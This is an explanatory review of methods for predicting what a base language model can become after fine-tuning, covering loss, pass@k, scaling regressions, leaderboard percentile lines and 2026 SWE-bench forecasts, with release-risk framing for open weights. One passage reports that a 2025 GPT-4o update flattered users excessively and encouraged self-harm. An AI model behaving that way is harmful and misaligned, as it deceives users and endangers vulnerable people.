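# Predicting how capable a base language model will become after fine-tuning

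## What is predicted, from what, and how success is scored

A base model is a language model that has completed only pretraining, the long first stage of training in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. It continues whatever text it receives, but it answers questions and follows instructions unreliably, so developers seldom ship one as a product. They first put it through post-training, which includes all the training after pretraining. Predicting how capable the post-trained model will be, using only measurements of the base model, is a young research problem. Much of this research aims to save money, because post-training every candidate base model is expensive and a decent forecast would let a developer drop the weak ones early.

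The forecast is also useful before a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because anyone who downloads them can train the model further and nobody can take the copies back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two OpenAI releases as an example. OpenAI ran GPT-4o on its own servers, so it was able to go back to the previous version when outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and users were downloading them more than three million times a month.

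A developer in that position has to assess, before release, versions of the model that nobody has made yet. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, asks developers to assess what a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights by fine-tuning, and to consider a range of possible variants.

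### How a base model becomes a finished one

The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because their documentation is unusually full. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then a short stage on long documents. Post-training of the reasoning version starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on prompts paired with desired answers that include long written-out reasoning. The model then goes through preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own attempts at a problem, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more probable.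 Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, point out that the usual RLVR algorithm makes progress on a problem only if at least one attempt succeeds, which is why some theorists focus on coverage, the probability a base model already gives to good answers.

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days of base training and about 9 days of post-training on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. The difference is larger in tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion post-training tokens against 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens for the Olmo 3 family, and 37.5 billion against 8 trillion for SmolLM3, another openly documented model. In both cases, post-training used less than 1 percent as many tokens as pretraining. Groups that could never afford pretraining may well be able to afford serious post-training,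 so a developer who releases weights has to take those groups into account.

A published base model has usually been through both pretraining and mid-training. The term "mid-training" has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes, and *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instructions and reasoning traces into their mid-training data, so the Olmo 3 base model had already been trained on the kind of text used in post-training. Measurements of such a model before post-training therefore reflect some of the preparation for it.

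From this one base, the Olmo team made a model that reasons at length, another that answers briefly and calls software tools, and a set of models trained by RLVR without SFT first. No single number can describe Olmo 3's capability after fine-tuning, because it depends on how the base is fine-tuned.

### Three different targets

Let θ be the base model, m a post-training method, and B its budget of compute and data. Y(θ, m, B) is the resulting model's score on a fixed test. The test conditions (prompt, tools, number of attempts) are part of the definition. Because training involves chance, two runs with the same θ, m and B can give somewhat different values of Y. A predictor is any quantity x(θ) computable from the base model alone. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) also requires taking all the measurements before looking at any post-training outcome. This is sensible because, with a dozen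 candidate predictors and a handful of models, one predictor will fit by luck.

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the pipeline as pretraining, mid-training and post-training, each applied to the result of the previous step, with the model scored only at the end. A developer training from scratch can choose all three steps together, while someone starting from downloaded weights can choose only the post-training.

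The size of the budget B can affect how much the base model matters. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made the programming model Codex by fine-tuning GPT models on 100 billion tokens of code. With one attempt per problem, a 12-billion-parameter GPT model solved none of their 164 test problems before fine-tuning and 28.8 percent after. The team was surprised to find that starting from a pretrained language model made training converge faster but didn't improve the results, and suspected this was because the fine-tuning dataset was so large. With a large enough B, "fine-tuning" includes training a new model from scratch, so any claim about what a base model can become is partly a claim about how much fine-tuning others will do.

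With this notation, three questions that sound alike come apart.

One version of the problem is to predict which of two base models will end up better under the same method, that is, whether Y(θ₁, m, B) is larger than Y(θ₂, m, B). *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) frames the problem as finding a score for base models whose ordering matches their ordering after post-training. An ordering is enough for choosing which model to invest in, but it doesn't show how capable any of the models will become. We could rank five models perfectly and still not know whether all of them or none of them will be dangerous.

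Another kind of prediction is the value of Y itself under one named method, such as the model's score after SFT on a particular set of 50,000 examples. This is harder, partly because models respond differently to the same training. Kang and colleagues put a Mistral model and Qwen3 models through identical SFT and RLVR. More SFT examples raised the Mistral model's final score. For the Qwen3 models, they substantially raised the score after SFT but did not change the score after RLVR. A formula fitted to one model family may therefore not hold for another.

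A release decision needs the highest score that any method in a stated set M could give, or max Y(θ, m, B) over all m in M. Tse and colleagues offer a usable way to define M by actor: ordinary users who never modify weights, skilled developers with a single machine and public tools, professional teams capable of full fine-tuning, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to the original developer's. They stress that the tiers are not independent, because a strong team can publish its modified model and the weakest user can then run it. If the weights are released permanently, it is therefore hard to defend an M limited to methods available to hobbyists.

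Any single fine-tuning experiment gives only a lower bound on this maximum. If one attempt reaches 60, the maximum is at least 60. Simulated attacks on the weights can raise that lower bound, but the best attack reaches the maximum only if nobody else in M could do better, which has to be argued separately. Tse and colleagues describe such attacks as giving tighter upper bounds than ordinary testing does, which is too generous if taken literally. The attacks also don't cover methods invented after the release, so a useful upper bound has to state a time span and a probability along with its level and its M.

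### Loss, perplexity and pass@k

Most predictors build on a few basic measurements. Loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token of a text:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens), summed over the T tokens of the text.

Perplexity is exp(L), and lower is better. If a model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the loss in natural logarithms is (0.693 + 2.079)/2 = 1.386 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Comparing models on loss or perplexity requires care because both are measured per token, and models split text into tokens differently. Chen and colleagues added special tokens for runs of spaces and could then represent code with about 30 percent fewer tokens, which changes the average loss per token for the same text.

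Loss measures how well a model predicts existing text. For problems with checkable answers, researchers more often sample attempts from the model and check whether they are correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Codex solved 28.8 percent of its test problems with one attempt each and 70.2 percent with 100 attempts each, so a single-attempt score can miss many problems that the model can sometimes solve.

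Estimating pass@k by drawing k samples once per problem is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of samples (200 in their experiments), count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. Suppose n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them consist entirely of failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. The obvious shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.2 and compute 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 0.67. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased. It comes out too low on average, whereas the formula is right on average because every group of five is itself a fair draw of five attempts. The benchmark figure is the mean of these estimates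 over all problems.

Pass@k has weaknesses that matter for forecasting. It depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the attempts are. For one 679-million-parameter model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Pass@k also counts lucky guesses as successes. Blind guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options reaches a pass@10 of 94 percent, so Qu recommends checking a sample of the successful attempts for valid reasoning. Finally, a count of zero is weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem, because no finite sample can distinguish an impossible solution from a rare one. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries on average will fail all 200 attempts about 13 percent of the time.

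### Correlation, error and coverage of intervals

Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the pairs of predictor and outcome follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Li and colleagues tested how well base models tell good responses from flawed ones, and report a strong correlation (r = 0.91) between those scores and the instruction-tuned versions' later scores on AdvancedIF, a test of following complicated instructions. But r stays the same if every outcome rises by 20 points, so r alone can't be used to establish what score a model will reach. Rank correlation, most commonly Spearman's, applies the same calculation to the models' ranks on the predictor and the outcome, ignoring the distances between scores.

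R-squared is the share of the variation in outcomes that a prediction accounts for. It equals one minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations from the mean. Kang and colleagues found an R-squared of 0.43 between scores after SFT and scores after RLVR in one set of Llama experiments, so the SFT score left more than half of the variation unexplained. For a fitted straight line, R-squared is the square of the correlation r, and the typical error is √(1 − r²) times the spread of outcomes, which is still 44 percent of the spread at r = 0.9.

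Pairwise accuracy suits the question of which model is better. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, trained 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model and counted how often, across all 1,225 possible pairs, a predictor picked the variant that did better after SFT. Ordinary perplexity was right in only 33 to 38 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for random guessing, although it tracks fine-tuning results well when researchers compare models of different sizes. A predictor's score therefore depends heavily on which models a study includes, because almost any predictor that improves with size will score well on a set that runs from tiny to huge.

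A forecaster can also predict a range. About 90 percent of all 90 percent prediction intervals should contain the outcome, and the share that does is called the intervals' coverage (unrelated to a base model's coverage of good answers). Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, use a one-sided range. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimate the score that 98 percent of post-trained models stay below, then check that line against models released later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models below the line stayed within two percentage points of the target, but on hard mathematics problems newer models exceeded the line more often than intended. Even a two-point miss could mean that twice as many models exceed the line as planned, 4 percent instead of 2. Zhang and colleagues also warn that models trained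 with a recipe that is rare in their data might score above the line at the same compute.

### Five invented models

Suppose a developer knows the value of a predictor, on an arbitrary scale, for five earlier base models, and how each model scored on a test of a dangerous skill after fine-tuning. The fitted scores come from the least-squares line, 4 + 15 × predictor.

| Model | Predictor | Score after fine-tuning | Fitted score | Actual minus fitted |
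|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 15 | 19 | −4 |
| B | 2 | 30 | 34 | −4 |
| C | 3 | 65 | 49 | +16 |
| D | 4 | 60 | 64 | −4 |
| E | 5 | 75 | 79 | −4 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.94, R-squared is 0.88, and Spearman's rank correlation is 0.90. The predictor orders all ten pairs correctly except C and D. Any of these figures would be a good result to report in a paper. But if the developer publishes the weights only when the fitted score is below 55, it holds back D and E and releases A, B and C, even though C's actual score after fine-tuning is 65.

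Even this understates the error of a real forecast, because C was used to fit the line. If C were the new model, it would have to be left out. The other four models lie exactly on the line 15 × predictor, so their correlation is 1. The forecast for C is then 45, which is 20 points too low, and an interval based on the size of past errors would have zero width. Building a bound with a stated probability takes different statistical tools and more models. If one base model in twenty behaved like C, a study of sixteen, the number for which Li and colleagues list scores, would have a 44 percent chance of including none of them.

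## Regressions across public models

Developers have published hundreds of base models, most of them with scores on the same few benchmarks. Forecasters can use these models as a ready-made dataset to find a formula that links something known about each base model to the scores people later got from it, then apply that formula to a new model. This takes little compute because it requires no training runs. But nobody designed the dataset, so the models differ in size, data and architecture all at once, and a handful of companies made most of them.

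### From benchmark scores to a common scale

To build a conventional scaling law, researchers train one model family (the same recipe at several sizes) and fit a curve that predicts error on some test from training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The curve often predicts poorly for other families. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model trained partly on synthetic text, was trained with about a quarter of the compute used for Meta's Llama-2 7B. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) lists Phi-2 at 58 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and Llama-2 7B at 44 percent. On HumanEval, the programming problems that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex, Phi-2 scored 49 percent and Llama-2 7B scored 13 percent.

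Ruan and colleagues therefore replace compute with a measure of capability derived from benchmark scores. They use the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the eight scores on which the models differ most, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component accounts for nearly 80 percent of the variation and is roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second gives more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming. Together the three account for about 97 percent of the variation, so three numbers per model can replace the eight scores with little loss of information.

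Within a family, a model's score S on a component rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its compute C:

S = u + v · log C,

where each family has its own u and v. For the first component, R-squared is above 0.9 in each family with a consistent recipe. This is less impressive than it sounds, since many families have only three or four members, and scores that rise steadily with size will lie near some straight line.

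To predict a new task, the team combines the three component scores into a single number P. It then passes P through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that keeps the forecast between 0 and 1:

P = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−P)).

The coefficients come from a least-squares fit to models with known scores on the task.

P has no natural unit, so the last step converts it to compute. Among the three Llama-2 models, P is roughly w · log C + b, where C is compute. Solving for log C gives (P − b)/w, the log of the compute a Llama-2 model would need to reach the same P. This changes the units of the axis but not the predictions.

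For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the published formulas are P = 1.09 · log₁₀C − 4.77 when the model answers directly and P = 2.04 · log₁₀C − 5.53 when the prompt gets it to write out its reasoning, where C is compute in units of 10²¹ FLOPs. Llama-2 7B used 84 units, which gives P = −2.67 and an expected accuracy of 6 percent for direct answers, and P = −1.60 and 17 percent with written reasoning. A model equivalent to a Llama-2 model trained with ten times as much compute should get 17 percent with direct answers and 61 percent with written reasoning. The benefit of writing out the reasoning therefore grows from about 10 percentage points to about 44.

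### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

In their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, then predicted the performance of the other 30. They included tasks that other researchers had called emergent because models seem to go abruptly from guessing to competence, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The component scores predicted the stronger models' performance much more accurately than compute did, and the apparent jumps looked like steep stretches of a smooth curve. The fit was poorer for converting text to phonetic symbols, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks tests a similar skill.

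Researchers can keep adjusting a method on old data until it happens to work, so the team also published its formulas in May 2024 and tested them on models released later. By 1 September it had 20 such models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts were reasonable and again beat those based on compute, although the team concedes that its forecasts for direct answers on GSM8K were "a bit off".

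This is decent evidence that a few standard scores predict a model's other scores. But the method can only fit a curve if some earlier models can already do the task, so it can't be used for a dangerous skill that no public model has yet. The extension to harder benchmarks left out IFEval and MuSR because existing open models showed only trivial performance on them.

Ruan and colleagues also say that they can predict the effect of "post-training interventions", but they tested only two, and neither changes the model's weights, so the training budget B is zero. Chain-of-thought prompting uses eight worked examples to get the model to write out its reasoning. Self-consistency has the model answer five times and takes the most common answer. The team lists fine-tuning as future work. A forecast of 61 percent on GSM8K therefore estimates what someone could get by prompting the model, and it puts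 no limit on what they could get by training it.

The team predicted how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do as agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, on two collections of such tasks, using a regression fitted only to weaker models. But the predictors were benchmark scores of the instruction-tuned models, so the regression relates two sets of test results for the same fine-tuned model and doesn't predict what fine-tuning will do to a base model. In an extra check with a larger held-out group, the forecasts were somewhat too low, which is the worse direction of error for anyone deciding whether to release a model.

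### A line near the top of the fine-tuned scores

Zhang and colleagues, whose 98 percent line came up in the previous section, do work with fine-tuned models. They use about 5,000 existing leaderboard results and roughly 2,000 models that they tested themselves, with releases from 2022 to 2026. Their predictor is the base model's pretraining compute and nothing else, so Phi-2 and a mediocre model with the same compute would get the same forecast. With z = log₁₀C, the line is

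q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + bz))), with b ≥ 0.

Here y₀ is the floor, y₀ + L is the ceiling, and the condition on b stops the line from falling as compute grows.

Zhang and colleagues fit a line near the top of the scores, rather than through the middle as least squares would, by minimising a smoothed version of the pinball loss. A model that scores r points above the line adds 0.98r to the loss, while one that scores r points below adds 0.02r, so the line rises until only about 2 percent of the models are above it. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, slightly more than Llama-2 70B used, the line is at 83 percent on IFEval (following instructions that a program can check), 54 percent on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark and 42 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

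Zhang and colleagues argue against fitting the maximum score because it grows with the number of people who try, and one odd model can set it. For example, a fine-tune of Llama-3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83 percent on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and 48 percent on the hard mathematics. The next-best fine-tunes of that base scored 36 and 8 percent. Overfitting to the benchmarks or leaked answers could explain the gap, but they did not investigate. Ignoring the maximum is sensible for a company that wants to know what a competent team can usually achieve, but less so for a developer worried about misuse, because a release decision depends on the maximum. The data for the first quarter of 2025 include 197 fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B alone, so the top 2 percent would be about four models.

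To test the line, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the line on one period and checked it against the next. Across six benchmarks and three such tests, the share of models below the line differed from its target by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. Compute does help, but these tests were fairly easy because each test period lasted only three months and they scored only models within the range of compute that both periods shared.

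### The mathematics line keeps moving

They also compared official base models with the line for fine-tuned ones. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge, the base models were already close to the line, but on hard mathematics and IFEval they were far below it. Fine-tuning adds the most on those two benchmarks, and they are also where newer models exceeded the line too often. The line held on the other four benchmarks, but fine-tuning adds much less there, so the result is weaker evidence that anyone can forecast the effects of fine-tuning than "four out of six" suggests.

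Mathematics is the clearest failure. Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate model that uses parameter count and release date. For a language model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated 98th-percentile score on hard mathematics rises from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, the estimate rises from 15 to 52 percent.

By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a 13-billion-parameter model reaches 10²⁴ FLOPs after about 13 trillion tokens. The compute-based line gives 54 percent for such a model, while the later estimate suggests it might get 94 percent. That 40-point gap is hard to dismiss, although the comparison is rough because the two fits handle time differently, and some of the rise in scores may come from training on questions like those in the test.

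Zhang and colleagues also tested models released up to a year after the leaderboard closed in March 2025. Several models, mainly those trained with more compute, scored above the earlier line for mathematics, but the lines for the other benchmarks still held. Among frontier models, including closed ones, they found no tendency for scores on hard mathematics to rise with compute.

They attribute the line's movement to algorithmic progress. Any such line reflects only the methods people had tried when it was fitted and the results they had made public. Few public fine-tunes from mid-2024 used RLVR, so a line fitted to them could hardly account for RLVR's later effect on mathematics scores.

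Zhang and colleagues also argue that compute predicts a model's potential better than the base model's score does. Base models with more compute often score lower than those with less, whereas the best fine-tuned scores rise much more consistently with compute. Part of this may be an artefact, because each base model has one score while its best fine-tuned version is chosen from dozens. Their results on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, are harder to explain this way. Larger base models had no clear advantage over smaller ones, but fine-tuned versions of the larger models did. Two base models with the same score can therefore reach different scores after fine-tuning.

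### Thousands of fine-tunes, few base models

Fine-tunes of the same base share its pretraining data, architecture and compute, so they are not independent evidence about how compute relates to capability. Across the four periods, Zhang and colleagues list 26 base models with at least ten fine-tunes in a period, all from Meta, Alibaba, Google, Microsoft or Mistral. In the last period, 17 such base models account for 1,115 fine-tunes. Only one of the 17, Llama-2 70B, has more than 14 billion parameters, and it has ten fine-tunes. Ten models are too few to estimate a 98th percentile, so at that size the fitted line depends heavily on the assumed sigmoid shape.

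A standard correction for clustered data shows roughly how much information is lost. With m models per group and a correlation of ρ within groups, the effective sample size for estimating an average is the total number of models divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the 1,115 fine-tunes came in 17 equal groups of about 66 and ρ were 0.5, they would provide as much information about an average as about 33 independent models. Estimating a 98th percentile takes more data than estimating an average.

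The 21 families of Ruan and colleagues overlap too. They count CodeLlama as a separate family, although Meta made it by training Llama-2 further on code. Their main split uses Llama-2 7B for fitting and holds out Llama-2 13B and 70B for prediction. The preregistered test had less overlap, but it included Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Yi-1.5, which are all successors to families in the original table. A stricter test would leave all of one developer's models out of the fit and then predict them.

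Results also depend on which models go into the fit. Ruan and colleagues chose 12 models for their spread of capabilities, and a fit to those predicted about as well as a fit to all 47. Fits to random sets did much worse, even with 16 models. A forecaster who uses whatever models are popular could have something closer to a random set.

### Agent forecasts for early 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) extrapolated how well the best finished models would do by given dates, so anyone can now check their predictions. Because they did not measure base models, their work is more a test of regression across public models than of prediction from a base model.

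They compared six methods. Two use a sigmoid to predict a benchmark score directly from release date or compute. The other four first use a line to predict a general measure of capability, then use a sigmoid to predict the benchmark score from that measure. The general measure is either the first principal component or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two models' answers.

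Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models by fitting on older ones and predicting the best of the newer ones. Predicting the principal component from date, and then the score from the component, gave a typical error of 8 percentage points. Using Elo instead of the component gave 9.5 points, and the other methods gave between 10 and 20. They chose date and Elo for their real forecasts because developers no longer disclose the training compute of most frontier models, and almost all of these models have an Elo rating.

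They mainly forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems from real Python projects. For each problem, a model has to write a patch that passes hidden tests. The score depends heavily on the agent program around the model, which supplies tools and sets how many attempts it gets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems in the team's own simple program, while the best public program built on the same model solved 62.2 percent. So they made a low-elicitation forecast using results from their simple program alone and a high-elicitation forecast that included the best published results. The forecasts for January 2026 were 54 and 87 percent, respectively (55 and 85 in the paper's introduction).

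The high forecast was close but somewhat early. *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of largely self-reported scores from There's AI For That, has Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9 percent in November 2025 and no higher score until Opus 4.7 reached 87.6 percent in April 2026. A similar list from that April, insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), has GPT-5.3 Codex at 85 percent and Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9 percent. A miss of about six points is small for this benchmark. *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (gu-log, 2026) cites Anthropic research in which changing the size of the virtual machine alone moved scores by six points.

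gu-log also reports the February 2026 results of a leaderboard that gives every model only a command line and a basic loop. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8 percent, almost 23 points above the low forecast. By September, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97 percent with a similarly simple program.

| Forecast by Pimpale and colleagues | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
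| Low elicitation, January 2026 | 54% | 76.8% in February 2026 (gu-log) |
| High elicitation, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9%, best listed since November 2025 (There's An AI For That) |
| High elicitation reaches 90% | March 2026 (95% interval October 2025 to September 2027) | 93.9% by April 2026 (insidejob) |
| Low elicitation reaches 90% | January 2028 | 97% by September 2026 (Vals AI) |

The low-elicitation comparison is not exact, because Opus 4.5 ran at a high reasoning setting and so used more computation per problem. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too conservative for models trained to reason at length, because nearly all their data came from models that had improved mainly through more pretraining. This is probably a large part of why the forecast was too low. Developers changed how they post-train models, and a plain agent program could then do better than the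 specialised ones of a year earlier.

Forecasts based on a short series of frontier models are very uncertain. The team expected models to match the expert baseline on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research engineering, around December 2026, but the 95 percent interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

The reliability of SWE-bench Verified is also now in doubt. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark, which OpenAI itself released, increasingly contaminated and recommends another. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* calls it flawed and notes that Epoch made a major upgrade to its own agent program in February 2026, so Epoch's scores from before and after are not directly comparable. If leaked answers raised the 2026 scores, the low forecast was less wrong than it looks and the high forecast was more wrong.

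## Loss on domain text and likelihood of good answers

A developer worried about one subject, such as biology, could skip benchmarks and use the base model's loss to measure how well it predicts text on that subject. This requires no questions, answer keys or graders, and the developer can switch to newer text whenever models have trained on the old. The idea is plausible because a model can hardly predict a biology paper well without having learned some biology. But most studies compare a model's loss with the same model's test scores, and fewer check whether the loss before fine-tuning predicts the score after it.

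### What pretraining is worth in fine-tuning data

An early attempt at OpenAI predicted loss after fine-tuning, not skill. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models of many sizes on Python code, some from random weights and some from weights already pretrained on ordinary text. They then worked out how many additional characters of Python a model trained from scratch would have needed to match the loss of the pretrained one. They call this quantity the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it follows

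D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β,

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters (leaving out the embeddings). For models pretrained on text, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 140 million characters, or 475 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues illustrate the same case with a ratio of roughly 1,000, so the formula can be off by a factor of two. That is still decent for a curve that covers four orders of magnitude in model size and three in fine-tuning data. Because β is about twice α, making the model ten times larger helps about as much as collecting a hundred times more fine-tuning data.

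The content of the pretraining data matters too. When half of it was code in languages other than Python, k rose to 210,000, α fell to 0.096 and β stayed the same. The 40-million-parameter model would then get the equivalent of about 550 million characters, nearly four times as much as after pretraining on text alone. Two base models of the same size can therefore benefit quite differently from the same small fine-tuning set, and the people fine-tuning them may not know why.

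The formula applies only when fine-tuning data is scarce. When Python data was plentiful, the smallest pretrained models ended up worse than models trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, but they did not try hard to fix it and suspect that large models may behave differently. They tested only Python and measured only loss, and they don't know whether the result carries over to supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Estimating k and α also takes a series of fine-tuning runs, so no one can compute them from a base model alone.

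*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses the same approach and defines a "transfer gap", the most that pretraining could help on a given task if pretraining data were unlimited. This gap limits what more pretraining can contribute but not what someone could achieve with more fine-tuning data, so it is not the upper bound that a release decision needs.

### Falling loss without better translations

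Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* that loss after fine-tuning does not always track skill, which makes it less useful to predict. They pretrained a three-billion-parameter model on web text in English, German, French or Romanian, or on mixtures of English with one of the others. At intervals during pretraining, they fine-tuned a copy to translate from English and recorded its loss on held-out translations and its BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference.

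When the pretraining data contained both languages in equal parts, both measures improved steadily as pretraining went on. The loss followed

L = E + A / D^α,

and the BLEU score followed

BLEU = (log(A · D^α))^β,

where D is the number of pretraining tokens and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each curve. Isik and colleagues fitted the constants to the first four checkpoints, and the curves then predicted the later checkpoints well. The same form also fitted scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of question-answering and reading tasks.

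When models pretrained only on English were fine-tuned on 42 million or 210 million tokens of English-to-French translations, the loss kept falling with more pretraining, but beyond a certain point the BLEU score fluctuated or fell. Judging by the loss alone would therefore have given the false impression that more English text was helping. Pretraining only on German or only on Romanian had the same effect, but pretraining only on French did not.

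This failure is more serious because Isik and colleagues measured the loss after fine-tuning, on the same task they were scoring, which gave them a much better measurement than a developer gets from the base model. One probable reason for the mismatch is that the model sees the correct preceding words at every step when its loss is measured, but has to continue from its own words when it translates.

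It is also hard to predict when this will happen. Isik and colleagues score how well the pretraining languages match the task. English-only data scores 0.7, but it caused no such break in translation to German or Romanian. Even French-only pretraining, which scores zero for English-to-German, produced a smooth curve. The breaks occurred only in models that translated poorly anyway, so loss overestimated weak models, which is the safer error for a release decision.

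With 21 billion tokens of English–French translations, the amount of pretraining made almost no difference, and models with no pretraining did about as well. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues found when they made Codex. A developer can't rely on a poor base model to limit someone who has that much data for the task.

### Putting models on one scale

Hernandez and Isik could compare losses directly because all their models split text into tokens in the same way, but public models split it in different ways. Suppose model A splits a text of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 bits per token, and model B splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.4 bits. Model A has the lower loss per token, but its total loss on the text is 500 bits, compared with 480 for model B.

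The usual remedy is to divide the total by something that doesn't depend on the model. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, use bits per character:

BPC = −(1/T) · Σ log₂ p(token i | earlier tokens),

where the sum runs over all the tokens and T is the number of characters. Model A gets 0.50 and model B gets 0.48. Other researchers divide by bytes, which works the same way. The result is also a compression rate, because a standard technique called arithmetic coding can use the model's probabilities to store the text in about that many bits and recover it exactly.

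Huang and colleagues also gave every model the same context of 1,900 tokens, because a model that sees more of the preceding text can predict the next word better. They matched the text to the skill: general web pages for knowledge and common sense, Python repositories from GitHub for coding, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. Each collection had roughly 100 million characters or more, all from the second half of 2023 apart from some code from June, to reduce the chance that models had trained on it. (Text that did leak into the training data would make a model look better than it is, a problem that a later section takes up.)

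"Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly" compares 31 public models on 12 benchmarks. In each of the three areas it covers, the average score falls nearly linearly as bits per character rise, with a correlation of about −0.95. The models differed in developer, tokenizer, size and architecture, so this is good evidence that loss on well-chosen text tracks real differences in ability. A correlation of that size still leaves a typical error of about 31 percent of the standard deviation in scores. The comparison also left out poorly trained models, whose results would have been noisy.

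None of this tests whether loss predicts scores after fine-tuning, because the main study measured both the loss and the scores on the same base model. Huang and colleagues justified using base models partly by a common belief that a model acquires its abilities in pretraining and that they stay "relatively fixed" afterwards. That view was reasonable in early 2024, but the rise in fine-tuned scores described in the previous section makes it much harder to hold for mathematics now.

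The straight line may also hold less well for code. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) criticizes earlier work for treating code as ordinary language, although code has strict syntax and builds abstractions from explicit parts such as functions and classes. A model could presumably lower its loss on a repository by learning naming habits and boilerplate, without getting better at writing working programs.

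### The same fine-tuning for every model

Benchmark scores of base models can also mislead, because some models have been trained more on the test format. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment at DeepSeek in which adding multiple-choice questions to the training data raised scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU by more than ten points but left scores on TriviaQA, a test with open answers, unchanged. If loss disagrees with a benchmark, the error may therefore be in the benchmark score.

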